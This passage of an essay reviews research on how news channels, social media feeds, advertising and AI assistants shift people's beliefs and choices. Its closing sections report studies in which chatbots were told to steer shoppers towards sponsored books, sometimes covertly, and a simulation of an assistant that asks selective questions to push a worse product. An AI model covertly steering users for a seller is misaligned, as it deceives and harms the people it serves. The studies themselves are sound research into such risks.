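(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 > 1

Here λ1 is how much the AI trusts each person and λ2 is how much each person trusts the AI. With 100 people, an AI and trust of 0.1 in each direction, the left side is 1. In simulations, groups converged on the truth when it was 0.9 and always became confident of something false when it was 1.1. Qiu and colleagues note that trust in any one voice tends to shrink as a group grows. That would hold the left side down, so lock-in is less certain for a chatbot with millions of users than the number of users alone would suggest.

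The researchers also used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people arguing about topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. After each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority" that had seen all their opinions. By the end, they had converged near one extreme or the other on all four topics. This is weak evidence about real people, because the researchers set how much the simulated people trusted the authority and gave them no new evidence that might have pulled them back.

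Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. This variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates. When the researchers followed the heaviest users and adjusted for other differences, all six measures still showed a decline, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

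The researchers call this early evidence and say they aren't sure why the drops happened. The messages also show what people ask a chatbot about, which is only loosely connected to what they value. Someone who uses it all month for a single philosophy essay will mention fewer moral concepts, even though her morals haven't changed.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a more personal form of lock-in, in which each assistant keeps a slowly updated picture of its user's values and pulls her back towards it. Suppose that conditions change at a steady speed v and that everyone's values adapt to them at rate w. Leaving out random variation, their equations imply that people will trail behind by

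v × (1 + α/λ) / w

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is now how fast it updates its picture of the user. With no assistant, α is zero and the lag is v/w. If the pull is twice the updating rate, the lag is three times as long. An assistant that faithfully serves the person its user was last year can therefore hold her back without pushing any view of its own. But α is an assumption, and the model can't say how large it is for real users.

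### Do platforms make people easier to predict?

Ammann gives a version of the common argument that recommender systems make their users more predictable. A company that can influence its users doesn't have to predict what they would have done otherwise, because it can steer them towards behaviour it can foresee. Predictable users are more profitable, so she expects commercial pressure to make people's values simpler and more alike. An assistant that learned to order food for someone might do better on its own measures if that person always wanted a burger and fries.

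A commenter on the essay, who calls the 2022 work on preference shifts "our work", disputes this. They say that most recommenders are still myopic and don't plan changes in anyone's long-term predictability. Clickbait can raise the chance of a click today while making a person harder to predict later. Even for a system that did plan ahead, a restless user might be worth more than a steady one. Ammann replied that she basically agreed, and that the pressure comes from prediction combined with the economic setting in which companies use it.

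The commenter is right that engagement can rise while predictability falls. If the figures in the documentary case are the chances that the viewer watches, she does become more predictable, because a forecaster can be right only half the time at the start but 90% of the time about clips at the end. But suppose she had ignored nine documentaries in ten and came to watch half of the clips. Engagement would be five times as high, but a forecaster who was once right 90% of the time by always guessing "skip" could now be right only half the time. Rewarding a system for engagement would encourage it to cause this change, while rewarding it for accurate predictions would discourage it.

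The 2022 simulation can't settle the question either, because Carroll and colleagues built the effect into it. They used β, the reliability parameter in the Boltzmann formula, to make users' choices less random in some regions of preference space, and they set up the simulation so that less random choices brought more engagement. The simulated recommender then moved users towards one of those regions. This shows that a system can exploit a link between predictability and reward when one exists.

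Ammann's evidence from real platforms is that they tend to recommend what is already popular, which makes their recommendations less varied. The commenter thinks this is usually a side effect that doesn't benefit the system. The evidence also concerns what platforms show, and a person's tastes may stay just as broad when she is offered a narrower selection. Better predictions wouldn't show that her tastes had changed either, since the platform collects more data about her every month. A better test would randomly assign people to personalized or unpersonalized feeds for several months, then offer both groups the same varied selection and compare how well a forecaster with equal information about each group could predict their choices.

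## News, entertainment and social media feeds

Researchers have run a similar test by assigning social media users to different feeds for weeks at a time. They measured the users' opinions, but not how predictable the users became. The record for television is longer, because it reached whole towns and countries decades before software chose items for each viewer.

A broadcaster can affect Marta's choice between the car and the bus without arguing for either. If the local news reports every late bus and ignores the traffic jams, she will get a false picture of both. If it opens each evening with a story about exhaust fumes, she may give clean air more weight when she decides how to travel. A drama in which a likeable character reads novels on the bus shows her a kind of day she hadn't considered. Thousands of likes under a post about bus lanes suggest that other people would approve of her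 taking the bus. Selective reporting mainly affects her beliefs. The other influences are more likely to affect what she values, although a drama also gives her information, such as how other families live.

### A news channel arrives

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News in October 1996 as a cable channel to the right of the other main American television news outlets. Because Republicans were more likely than other people to watch it, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, used the channel's haphazard spread across towns to measure its influence. Cable companies had limited channel space and signed with Fox at different times. By November 2000, a company that had acquired one of the earliest signers carried Fox in 32.5% of its towns, compared with 7.5% for a company that had signed late. Neighbouring towns could therefore differ in whether they had the channel for reasons that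 had little to do with their politics.

DellaVigna and Kaplan compared voting in 9,256 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 in towns where Fox News was available than in towns where it wasn't. To check whether the towns with Fox had been drifting towards the Republicans anyway, they looked at the two previous election cycles and at towns that got the channel only after 2000. They found no sign of such a drift in either case.

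Such a small change in votes can still mean that the channel persuaded many of its viewers, because few people watched. Having Fox on cable raised the share of residents who watched at least half an hour a week by only 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points. Dividing the change in votes by this increase gives a persuasion rate of about 11% (0.4/3.7) to 28% (0.7/2.5). (The full formula also corrects for turnout and for viewers who already voted Republican, but these corrections nearly cancel here.) If viewers are instead defined as anyone who remembers watching Fox in the past week, the audience is several times larger and the rate falls to between 3% and 8%. A persuasion rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how exposure was defined.

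DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate the national effect at about 200,000 votes, which they think probably decided the very close 2000 presidential election. Some of those votes came from people who would not otherwise have voted. Turnout rose where Fox arrived, mostly in Democratic districts, though this result depended on which towns the researchers compared. They suspect that the channel mainly got conservatives in Democratic areas to vote. If so, this part of the effect was mobilization, as with the chatbot that collected signatures mostly from people who already supported the petition.

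Fox also raised the Republican vote for the Senate by 0.7 points, even in races it hardly covered. DellaVigna and Kaplan interpret this as a general shift in ideology, and it is some evidence that the channel did more than make one candidate look good. But a conservative who turns out for George W. Bush will probably also vote for the Republican Senate candidate on the same ballot, without any change in her beliefs or values.

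The effect had not shrunk by 2004. The channel was still on the air, so this doesn't show that persuasion lasts without repetition. The effect was weaker in towns with more cable channels, perhaps because viewers there heard other accounts of the same events.

### A month of the other side's news

Votes don't show what changed in viewers' minds. To find out, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (who later ran the eight-week chatbot experiment) used data from internet-connected televisions to identify households that watched a lot of Fox, and asked who would watch CNN for money. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, they paid 304 people $15 an hour to watch CNN and left 459 to watch what they liked.

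Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that the participants were mostly strong conservatives who had been watching about 14 hours of Fox's evening programmes a week. For four weeks in September 2020, the paid group averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week. Broockman and Kalla say in Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight* that these viewers answered 12.4 out of 15 quiz questions about the programmes correctly, so they do seem to have watched.

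The two channels covered different events. Fox barely reported that infection rates were much higher in the United States than in other countries. CNN gave much less coverage than Fox did to Trump's success in getting Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain to normalize relations. Broockman and Kalla call this "partisan coverage filtering", and it can mislead people even if every report is true.

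After a month, the paid group was less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes, and more supportive of voting by mail. They gave more importance to COVID-19 and less to the issues Fox emphasized. They were also 0.20 standard deviations more doubtful that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad. They rated Trump 3 points lower on a feeling thermometer, which measures how warmly people feel about someone, usually from 0 to 100.

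The viewers' attitudes to policing, race and climate change hardly changed. They didn't come to like CNN any better, and there was no detectable effect on how they voted. Most of the change was in what they believed was true and which problems they considered important. The unwelcome news didn't backfire. *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the published paper, explains that theories of motivated reasoning predict it would, because people resist such news so strongly.

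The change was also expensive. At $15 an hour, 23 hours of CNN cost about $350 per person. In 2024, a single conversation with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The two scales measure different things, but it isn't clear that a month of television changes people's views more than one conversation does.

Two months after the payments ended, most of the group had gone back to Fox, and their opinions were almost what they had been before the experiment. They may have forgotten what they had learned, but Broockman and Kalla think that partisan coverage "replenishes" partisan beliefs every day, and that it began to do so again. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because nobody kept the viewers away from Fox afterwards. If the researchers are right, some opinions that look fixed depend on watching the same news regularly, and would shift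 if people changed what they watched for good. Anyone who wanted to change opinions this way would have to control what people watch for years.

### Small families on television

Entertainment can influence a decision as important as how many children to have. In Brazil, the network Globo had an effective monopoly on making *novelas*, popular soap operas in which families were much smaller than real Brazilian ones. Globo's signal reached different areas at different times, which allowed La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) to study its effect on births in *Soap Operas and Fertility*. Using census data for 1970 to 1991, they found that women in areas with the signal had significantly fewer children.

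The effect was strongest among poorer women and women in the middle or late part of their childbearing years. This suggests that women stopped having children earlier, and did not just delay having them. The researchers found no evidence that Globo's choice of where to expand explained the result.

La Ferrara and colleagues found evidence that the soap operas themselves reduced births, beyond any effect of television giving couples something else to do in the evening. The evidence came from the content of the soap operas and the names parents gave their children. The names show that viewers copied the characters in at least one way.

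It's harder to say whether the novelas changed what women wanted. A mother of three who had always wanted a small family may have learned from a novela that she could have one without neighbours pitying her. Another may have wanted five children until she saw a life she liked better. The census records fewer births in both cases. Still, having fewer children has lifelong consequences, so it is much stronger evidence of influence than a survey answer. The result doesn't show that a broadcaster could have persuaded viewers to adopt any family size. Small families have practical advantages, and a network promoting families of ten might have had no success.

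### Free access to news that few people wanted

Fox and Globo drew audiences on their own, but people don't always use a source when they have access to it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) randomly gave some of 1,800 university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to a tool for getting around internet censorship. Nearly half of the students given the tool never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

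Some students with the tool also received modest incentives to visit Western news sites for four months. They read more foreign news and kept reading it after the incentives ended. At the end of the experiment, about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access. Students who had tried the news trusted foreign outlets more and would pay more for access, so Chen and Yang think most students had underestimated how useful it would be. If so, the students' beliefs about the news changed first, and then they wanted to read it.

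Access alone left the share of people who received the message, R in Zaller's two steps, close to zero. Yang told the American Economic Association that people think about the supply of information and forget demand, and that "we need to tell people where to look."

Students who received both access and encouragement knew more about censored events, were more pessimistic about the Chinese economy and trusted the government less. Across all outcomes, the median student in this group moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th, or about 0.2 standard deviations if the results follow a bell curve. They were also more likely to plan to study abroad. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, puts this increase at 64% relative to the starting level. Their plans to take part in protests didn't change.

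The experiment shows that a temporary push can start a lasting habit. But the students kept reading because they found something they valued. If the incentives had pushed them towards worthless material, they might have stopped reading it once the incentives ended.

### When researchers change the feed

A social media feed partly solves the problem of demand, because people open it anyway and software decides what they see first. In a study published in 2023, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 American election with chronological ones, which show posts from the accounts someone follows, newest first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the change substantially altered the political content people saw and made them engage less with the platforms, but had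 no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarization.

Other studies on Meta's platforms, which looked at like-minded content and amplified political news, found no effect on attitudes either. Studies of YouTube and Google's search engine found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which a person sees more and more one-sided material. But this finding is about what the software shows people, and a feed could influence someone without becoming more one-sided.

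In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X, which let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. They suspected that turning an algorithm off was the wrong way to test its effect on people it had already influenced. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, which switched the algorithm on for some users, switched it off for others, and left the rest on the feed they had. They paid participants to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks and surveyed the 4,965 who completed the study.

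The table gives the effects in standard deviations. In the rows about opinions, a positive number means a more conservative or pro-Kremlin answer.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| War in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes | 0.12 | 0.02 |
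| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Apart from the zero in the last row, all the effects of switching the algorithm on are larger than chance would easily produce, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Users whose algorithm was switched on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to be sure.

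These effects are about a third as large as the effect of one openly persuasive conversation in Kalla's chatbot experiment, but over three times his estimate for eight weeks of stealth persuasion. They also didn't require anyone to agree to listen.

The algorithm favoured conservative posts only slightly. They made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The mix of accounts changed much more, with posts from news organizations falling from 26.7% to 11.3% and those from political activists rising from 21.5% to 27.3%. The average post in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes. Because these differences occurred together, the experiment can't show whether the slant, the activists or the apparent popularity influenced people.

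### Why switching it off did nothing

People with the algorithm switched on also began to follow different accounts. Among them, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who follow an activist keep seeing that activist's posts after they turn the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this is why turning it off changed so little on X, and perhaps on Meta's platforms too. The explanation also fits the CNN experiment, whose participants went back to their old channel and their old opinions, whereas X users keep the accounts they followed and may keep the opinions too.

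New accounts probably aren't the whole explanation. Among people who had been using the algorithmic feed all along, only about a tenth followed any account that the researchers counted as conservative, so many people's opinions stayed the same for some other reason. Users of the two feeds may also have differed from the start, because people have to actively choose the chronological feed, and those who do may react differently to what an algorithm shows them. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, which made little difference, but they couldn't adjust for personality.

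Seven weeks of X's algorithm did not change people's feelings about the two parties. Another team did change those feelings in a 2025 experiment in *Science*, which Gauthier and colleagues describe. Without X's cooperation, those researchers used a browser extension to move posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party up or down within X's algorithmic feed. This changed affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other one. The contrast suggests that deliberately ranking posts by hostility can change feelings about parties, even if a general change of feed does not.

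Some experiments had people leave a platform completely instead of changing their feed. In 2018, people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized. In 2020, deactivation lowered reported votes for Trump relative to his opponent, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Deactivation also removes friends' posts and the time spent scrolling, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

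### What one person's feed can't show

All these feed experiments changed what some people saw while everyone else's platform stayed the same. If an algorithm also influences a user through her friends, most of that influence remains after she switches to a chronological feed. Politicians and activists will also keep writing whatever does well with the algorithm, and she will read some of it in her new feed.

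A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a feed changes each user's attitude by d directly, and that she also picks up a fraction s of the average change among the people around her. An experiment that alters only her feed measures d. If the feed changes for everyone, the average change is

d / (1 − s)

If the direct effect is 0.12 standard deviations and s is 0.5, the total effect is 0.24. If s is 0.9, the total is 1.2, which would transform a country's politics. But s can also be negative, because people may react against what they see others coming to believe. If s is −0.5, the total is only 0.08. An experiment on separate individuals gives the same result in all three cases, so we can't use it to determine s. This makes the total uncertain, but doesn't support the claim that it is large.

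A few measurements show how far influence spreads between people. When a student in Chen and Yang's experiment read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. The researchers consider this small, but it concerns knowledge of events, and students also have friends outside their rooms. In their simulation, encouraging every student to read foreign news would be enough to inform the entire student population, whereas giving the tool to many more students without encouragement would leave censorship largely intact. They note that their calculation holds the government's response fixed. A real government might well react to a whole generation of students reading the foreign press.

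The long-term effect also depends on how much of it lasts. If X's algorithm added another 0.12 standard deviations every seven weeks and nothing faded, the total after a year would be about 0.9. If only 40% of the accumulated effect carried over from each seven-week period to the next, the total would never exceed 0.20.

Figures from X suggest that the algorithm's effect on opinion does not keep growing for years. After seven weeks, 25.2% of people who had switched to the algorithm called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 23.4% of those who had been using it all along. The shares with negative views of Ukraine's president were 40.9% and 41.0%. The new users had apparently caught up with the old ones in less than two months. The evidence is weak because the two groups differed in other ways and both questions concerned recent events.

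Studies of whole places avoid part of the problem. When DellaVigna and Kaplan compared towns, their result included the effect of anything Fox viewers told their neighbours, and the vote still moved by less than a percentage point. The Brazilian study covered whole areas over two decades, long enough for smaller families to become normal in a neighbourhood. Neither study could detect influence that spread everywhere at once. If Fox changed what Republican politicians said across the country, voters in towns without the channel would have heard it too, and a comparison between towns would miss that effect.

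## Advertising to adults and to children

*TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) puts American spending on advertising at $256 billion in 2019, including $66 billion on television. Companies spend this money to change what people buy, and sales are easier to measure than opinions. Advertising therefore provides fairly good evidence of how far rich and experienced persuaders can change people's behaviour, though it is less clear whether they change what people want.

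### What an advertisement might change

Suppose Marta sees a commercial for a brand of coffee and starts buying it. The commercial may have informed her that the coffee costs less than her usual brand, without changing her tastes. Or it may have persuaded her, in the sense of giving her a new taste for this coffee.

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed another explanation in 1993. They treated an advertisement as a complement to the product, meaning that having one makes the other worth more, as butter does for bread. If the commercial shows elegant people drinking the coffee in Rome, Marta may enjoy each cup more because it reminds her of Rome. Write U(x, A) for the value she gets from x cups of coffee and A advertisements. The two are complements when

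∂²U / ∂x∂A > 0

which means that more advertising raises the value of one more cup. The function U describes her tastes, and it never changes.

Sales figures alone can't distinguish this account from persuasion, because both predict that Marta buys more coffee after seeing the commercial. They differ on whether she is better off. Becker and Murphy could count her extra enjoyment as a gain, but someone who thinks the commercial changed her tastes has to decide whether to judge by her old tastes or her new ones, as with the viewer who came to like provocative clips.

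In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producers in rich economies use advertising to create many of the wants that their goods then satisfy, so satisfying those wants is a poor reason to produce more. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn nearly all their wants from others, apart from the most basic ones. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody had written any, he argued, but that doesn't make literature worthless. He also denied that any one producer can determine what people want, because each producer is only one influence among many.

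Hayek was right that the origin of a want doesn't settle its worth. His claim that no producer can determine people's wants is about how easily people can be steered, and whether it is true depends partly on how much advertising increases sales.

### How much extra advertising sells

Economists usually measure the effect of advertising on sales with the advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales caused by a 1% increase in advertising. If the elasticity is 0.01, 10% more advertising raises sales by about 0.1%. A brand that sells a million jars of coffee a year would sell about a thousand more.

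Estimating an elasticity is difficult because companies advertise where and when they expect to sell. An ice cream maker that advertises in July will sell a lot that month even if the commercials have no effect. Shapiro and colleagues dealt with this by using variation that comes from how American companies buy television time. The companies buy as much as 80% of it well in advance, and the rest depends on which slots are available or cheap in each city, so the amount of advertising in a particular city and week is partly accidental. The researchers compared sales in the same stores over time, and adjusted for seasons, national trends and prices.

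They did this for 288 brands of packaged consumer goods. The median elasticity was 0.014 and the mean was 0.023, counting future sales as well as current ones. Two thirds of the estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier summaries of published research had averages above 0.15, perhaps because studies that found large effects were more likely to be published, or because the studies didn't adjust enough for companies' choices about where to advertise. Experiments in the 1980s that randomly assigned commercials to cable households found an average of 0.05 for established products, which is closer to the newer figures.

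The difference between these estimates matters a lot to an advertiser. Suppose a brand has sales of $100 million a year, a third of which is profit before the cost of advertising. It spends $5 million on television advertising and is considering spending another $500,000, or 10% more. With an elasticity of 0.15, sales rise by $1.5 million and the extra profit just covers the cost. With an elasticity of 0.014, sales rise by $140,000 and the extra profit is about $47,000.

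Shapiro and colleagues estimate that over 80% of the brands lost money on the last part of their advertising. Only about a third made back the cost of their whole schedule, though the estimates are uncertain and the true share could be higher. The researchers suggest that some managers believe the older, larger estimates, and that others may fear for their careers if they show that their own advertising doesn't pay.

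Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found something similar in experiments with eBay's search engine advertisements, published in 2015. When eBay stopped buying the advertisements that appeared when people searched for "eBay", nearly all of those people clicked on the free link to eBay instead. When the company stopped advertising on other searches in randomly chosen parts of the United States, sales there hardly changed on average. The advertisements did bring in some people who had seldom or never bought from eBay. This fits the idea that advertising mostly informs, because regular customers had the least to learn.

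### Why brand preferences still last

*The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow, 2012) found that where Americans used to live affects what they buy now, although these results seem to suggest that people's tastes in brands are hard to move. People who move to another state can buy the same products as their new neighbours, at the same prices, so if they keep buying the brands that were popular where they came from, supply can't explain it. The paper found that such preferences are very persistent and account for 40% of the geographic variation in brands' market shares.

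Extra advertising can have small effects even if advertising builds strong preferences over many years. Shapiro and colleagues measured the effect of a brand advertising somewhat more than usual in a given week, allowing for effects that lasted up to a year. They also adjusted for lasting differences between stores, which would remove from their estimates any local loyalty that decades of advertising had built up. Their method wasn't designed to detect the kind of preference that Bronnenberg and colleagues studied.

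Even within a year, the effect of all of a brand's advertising can be much larger than the effect of a little more. In the model used by Shapiro and colleagues, sales are proportional to

(1 + A)^β

where A is the accumulated stock of advertising, with older advertising counting for less, and β is approximately the elasticity. If A is 100 units and β is 0.014, then 10% more advertising raises sales by 0.13%. Losing the whole stock would lower them by about 6%. That second figure relies on the formula holding all the way down to zero, which is a strong assumption for a brand that has never stopped advertising.

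The evidence from people who move doesn't show that advertising created their preferences. Someone who grew up with a brand has also eaten it hundreds of times, seen it in her parents' kitchen and perhaps found it cheaper than the alternatives. Advertising may have led to the first purchase, and habit could have sustained the preference after that. Lasting preferences also make people harder for the next advertiser to steer. Bronnenberg and colleagues conclude that these preferences create large barriers for new brands entering a market.

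### Carrots from McDonald's

If brand preferences form early, advertisers have good reason to start with children. *Effects of fast food branding on young children's taste preferences* (2007) tested whether a brand can change how food tastes to them. Sixty-three American children aged 3 to 5 tasted five pairs of identical foods and drinks, with one item in each pair in McDonald's packaging and the other in plain packaging. The children said whether one tasted better, and the researchers scored each answer as 1 for McDonald's, 0 for no difference and −1 for plain.

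The average score was 0.37, meaning the share of answers favouring McDonald's was 37 percentage points higher than the share favouring plain packaging. The median child scored 0.20, choosing McDonald's just one more time than plain packaging across the five pairs. The effect was larger among children who had more televisions at home or ate at McDonald's more often.

Charlene Elliott, who studies food marketing at the University of Calgary, objected that young children might just prefer a pretty wrapper. Her team repeated the experiment with 65 Canadian preschoolers and added two comparisons (Elliott, 2014, *Taste and Preschoolers*). The children again preferred food in McDonald's wrapping to food in plain white wrapping. But they did not prefer it to food in a colourful wrapper with no brand, or in one from Starbucks, which only 12.6% of them could identify. The children who noticed a difference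 between the carrots more often preferred those in the Starbucks wrapper.

This weakens the case that years of advertising had changed the children's tastes, but it doesn't refute it, because wrapper colour doesn't explain why the original effect was larger among regular McDonald's customers. More than two-thirds of the American children recognized the McDonald's packaging, according to NEJM Clinician, and an assistant pointed it out to the rest. Only about half of the Canadian children could identify the brand, so they may have been a poor group for testing its effect.

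The children were easy to influence, as a coloured wrapper changed how they said a carrot tasted. But a taste test doesn't show what they will eat later. *Impact of food, beverage, and alcohol brand marketing on consumptive behaviors*, a systematic review, found that children generally preferred branded food to unbranded food, while the two experiments on how much they ate gave mixed results. Packaging also seems to sell some foods less well than others. Cartoon characters have influenced children's choice of snack less for carrots than for gummy fruit snacks.

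### Does it help to know what advertising is for?

Young children watch commercials much as they watch any other entertainment. *Beyond Food Promotion*, a 2015 review of research on the food industry, reports that children under eight can't recognize an advertisement's real purpose. If recognizing that purpose protected children, commercials should work less well on older ones.

Of the two food advertising experiments described earlier, only the one with coupons found this. Age is a rough guide to understanding, and older children also differ in how much they already know about the food.

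Knowing that a commercial is meant to sell something may not protect viewers much when it makes no claim they could doubt. For example, a nine-year-old who sees a cartoon tiger having fun with a bowl of cereal may grow fond of the tiger even if she knows the commercial is meant to sell the cereal.

Connell, Brucks and Nielsen (2014), in *Advertising Exposure Can Create Biased Product Evaluations That Persist into Adulthood*, looked for this fondness in adults. Bayes Business School's *How childhood advertising exposure can influence long-term attitudes* describes the four experiments. Participants saw advertising characters that had been common either in their childhood or only after they had grown up, then rated how healthy the products were. They rated sugary cereals and chips as healthier if they had seen the advertising before the age of 13. The bias tended to be stronger when they felt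 warmer towards the character, and it carried over to new products the researchers had invented.

Connell and colleagues also found that affection kept people from correcting the bias even when they were able and motivated to do so. These adults knew what advertising is for. Reminders of the advertising produced a stronger bias than reminders of eating the product, which suggests that breakfast habits weren't the only cause. However, the researchers couldn't randomly assign which advertisements people saw as children, and old characters may differ from newer ones in ways that have nothing to do with age. The outcome was also a belief about nutrition, and someone who thinks too well of a cereal may still not buy it.

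### Who steers the shopping

The objection to Kulveit's comparison between AI and parents included a claim that children's wishes influence their parents' spending. This is partly true, since children do influence purchases of products meant for them, particularly the type and brand. But a boy who chooses the cereal hasn't necessarily changed how much his parents spend on food, let alone what car they drive. His father may also buy the cereal to please him without ever liking it, in which case the boy has influenced a purchase without changing his father's tastes.

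Marketers may target children because children's preferences are strong, as the objector thought, but they might equally do so because children are easy to influence and can persuade parents whom a commercial can't. In that case, advertisers gain some of the child's influence over what the family buys. Bayes Business School adds that many characters have existed for decades, so parents may say yes more readily because they loved the same character as children, though none of those four experiments measured this.

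Governments have tried to limit this influence. In 2016, Chile restricted marketing to children under 14 for food high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories. Families bought fewer sugary drinks afterwards. But the same law required warning labels on such food and kept it out of schools, so the fall in purchases doesn't show how much the marketing rules achieved.

Comparing Chile with other countries doesn't solve the problem. In *The impact of fast food marketing on brand preferences*, a survey of people aged 10 to 17 in six countries, the odds of preferring McDonald's were 45% lower in Chile than in Canada, while the odds of preferring KFC were 40% higher. Marketing rules that apply to both chains can't easily explain opposite differences. Across the six countries, young people who reported seeing McDonald's marketing had 2.3 times the odds of preferring it. The marketing could explain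 some of that association, but young people who love burgers are also more likely to notice and remember burger advertisements.

### An assistant with something to sell

An AI shopping assistant can ask customers what they like and answer their doubts, which a television commercial can't do. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), 528 British participants chatted with an assistant for ten minutes about two novels by Haruki Murakami. The researchers randomly assigned which novel the assistant would favour and told it to stress that book's strengths and play down its weaknesses without lying. Participants then said which book they would buy, though they spent no money.

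The share of participants choosing a given novel differed by about 36 percentage points depending on which novel the assistant favoured. The study had no neutral assistant, but if the steering was equally strong in both directions, it changed choices by about 18 points compared with even-handed advice. Participants also rated the favoured book 19% more attractive.

The study's title exaggerates how hidden the steering was. Only 39% of participants failed to notice it, and the researchers had told everyone that the assistant served a hypothetical seller who preferred to sell certain books. But the assistant also had a clear effect on the participants who noticed, so noticing did little to protect them.

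One conversation shows how the steering could work. A participant said they liked fantasy and crime novels. The assistant, which had to sell the more realistic of two books, admitted that the other might suit a fantasy reader better. It then suggested that leaving one's usual genres is exciting, and the participant agreed. When it presented the realistic novel as a choice for someone with an adventurous spirit, the participant became willing to try it. The assistant had found an existing preference, a liking for variety, that favoured this book, so it didn't need to create a new one.

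### Half of the remaining shoppers

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a more realistic test with 2,012 frequent readers of e-books. Each chose a book to receive from a large catalogue of real titles, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the rest.

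| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placed first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. People using the search engine chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, close to the roughly 20% expected from random choice, so a high position in the search results had almost no effect. With the chatbot, the figure was 61.2%. Using the search engine as the baseline, the chatbot persuaded (0.612 − 0.224) / (1 − 0.224), or 50%, of the people who would otherwise have chosen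 an unsponsored book.

Labels and a warning lowered the share of people choosing sponsored books by 5.7 points, which could be chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent lowered that share much more, though the covert version kept nearly half of the open version's advantage over search. Hiding intent weakened Kalla's political chatbot much more than the bookselling one, perhaps because the political chatbot had to wait until someone mentioned economic policy. Shoppers ask the bookselling chatbot about books, so it can discuss its product even when it hides its intent.

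The effect and an advertising elasticity of 0.014 measure different things, although the effect looks much larger. A commercial for a familiar soup reaches people who mostly aren't shopping and already have a favourite. The chatbot advised people as they chose from a catalogue in which many books might suit them about equally well. These people also didn't care very much about the result. About two thirds accepted when the researchers offered them a dollar in exchange for the book.

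### Changed tastes or steered choices?

Salvi and colleagues used that offer to test whether the chatbot had created real interest. Participants who had used a persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else. The researchers then told participants which books were sponsored and let them decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot and by 1.2 points in the search group. Most people who had wanted the book still wanted it, which the researchers take as a sign of genuine conviction.

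The result shows that the chatbot wasn't selling people books they disliked, but it would be the same if their tastes had never changed. A reader who likes crime novels might value twenty in the catalogue at just over a dollar each. If a chatbot moves her from one to another, it changes which author gets the sale, and she has no reason to give the book up when she learns why she chose it.

An assistant can steer someone towards a worse product by choosing which questions to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests this with simulated shoppers. Suppose Marta wants a kettle and cares twice as much about quiet as about speed. The sponsored kettle scores 9 for speed and 2 for quiet, and another scores 5 and 9, so they are worth 13 and 23 to her. If the assistant asks only how much she cares about speed, it can use her truthful answer to recommend the sponsored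 kettle, which is worth 10 less to her, without changing her preferences. In the simulations, asking neutral questions was already a strong defence, and a more complicated safeguard added little.

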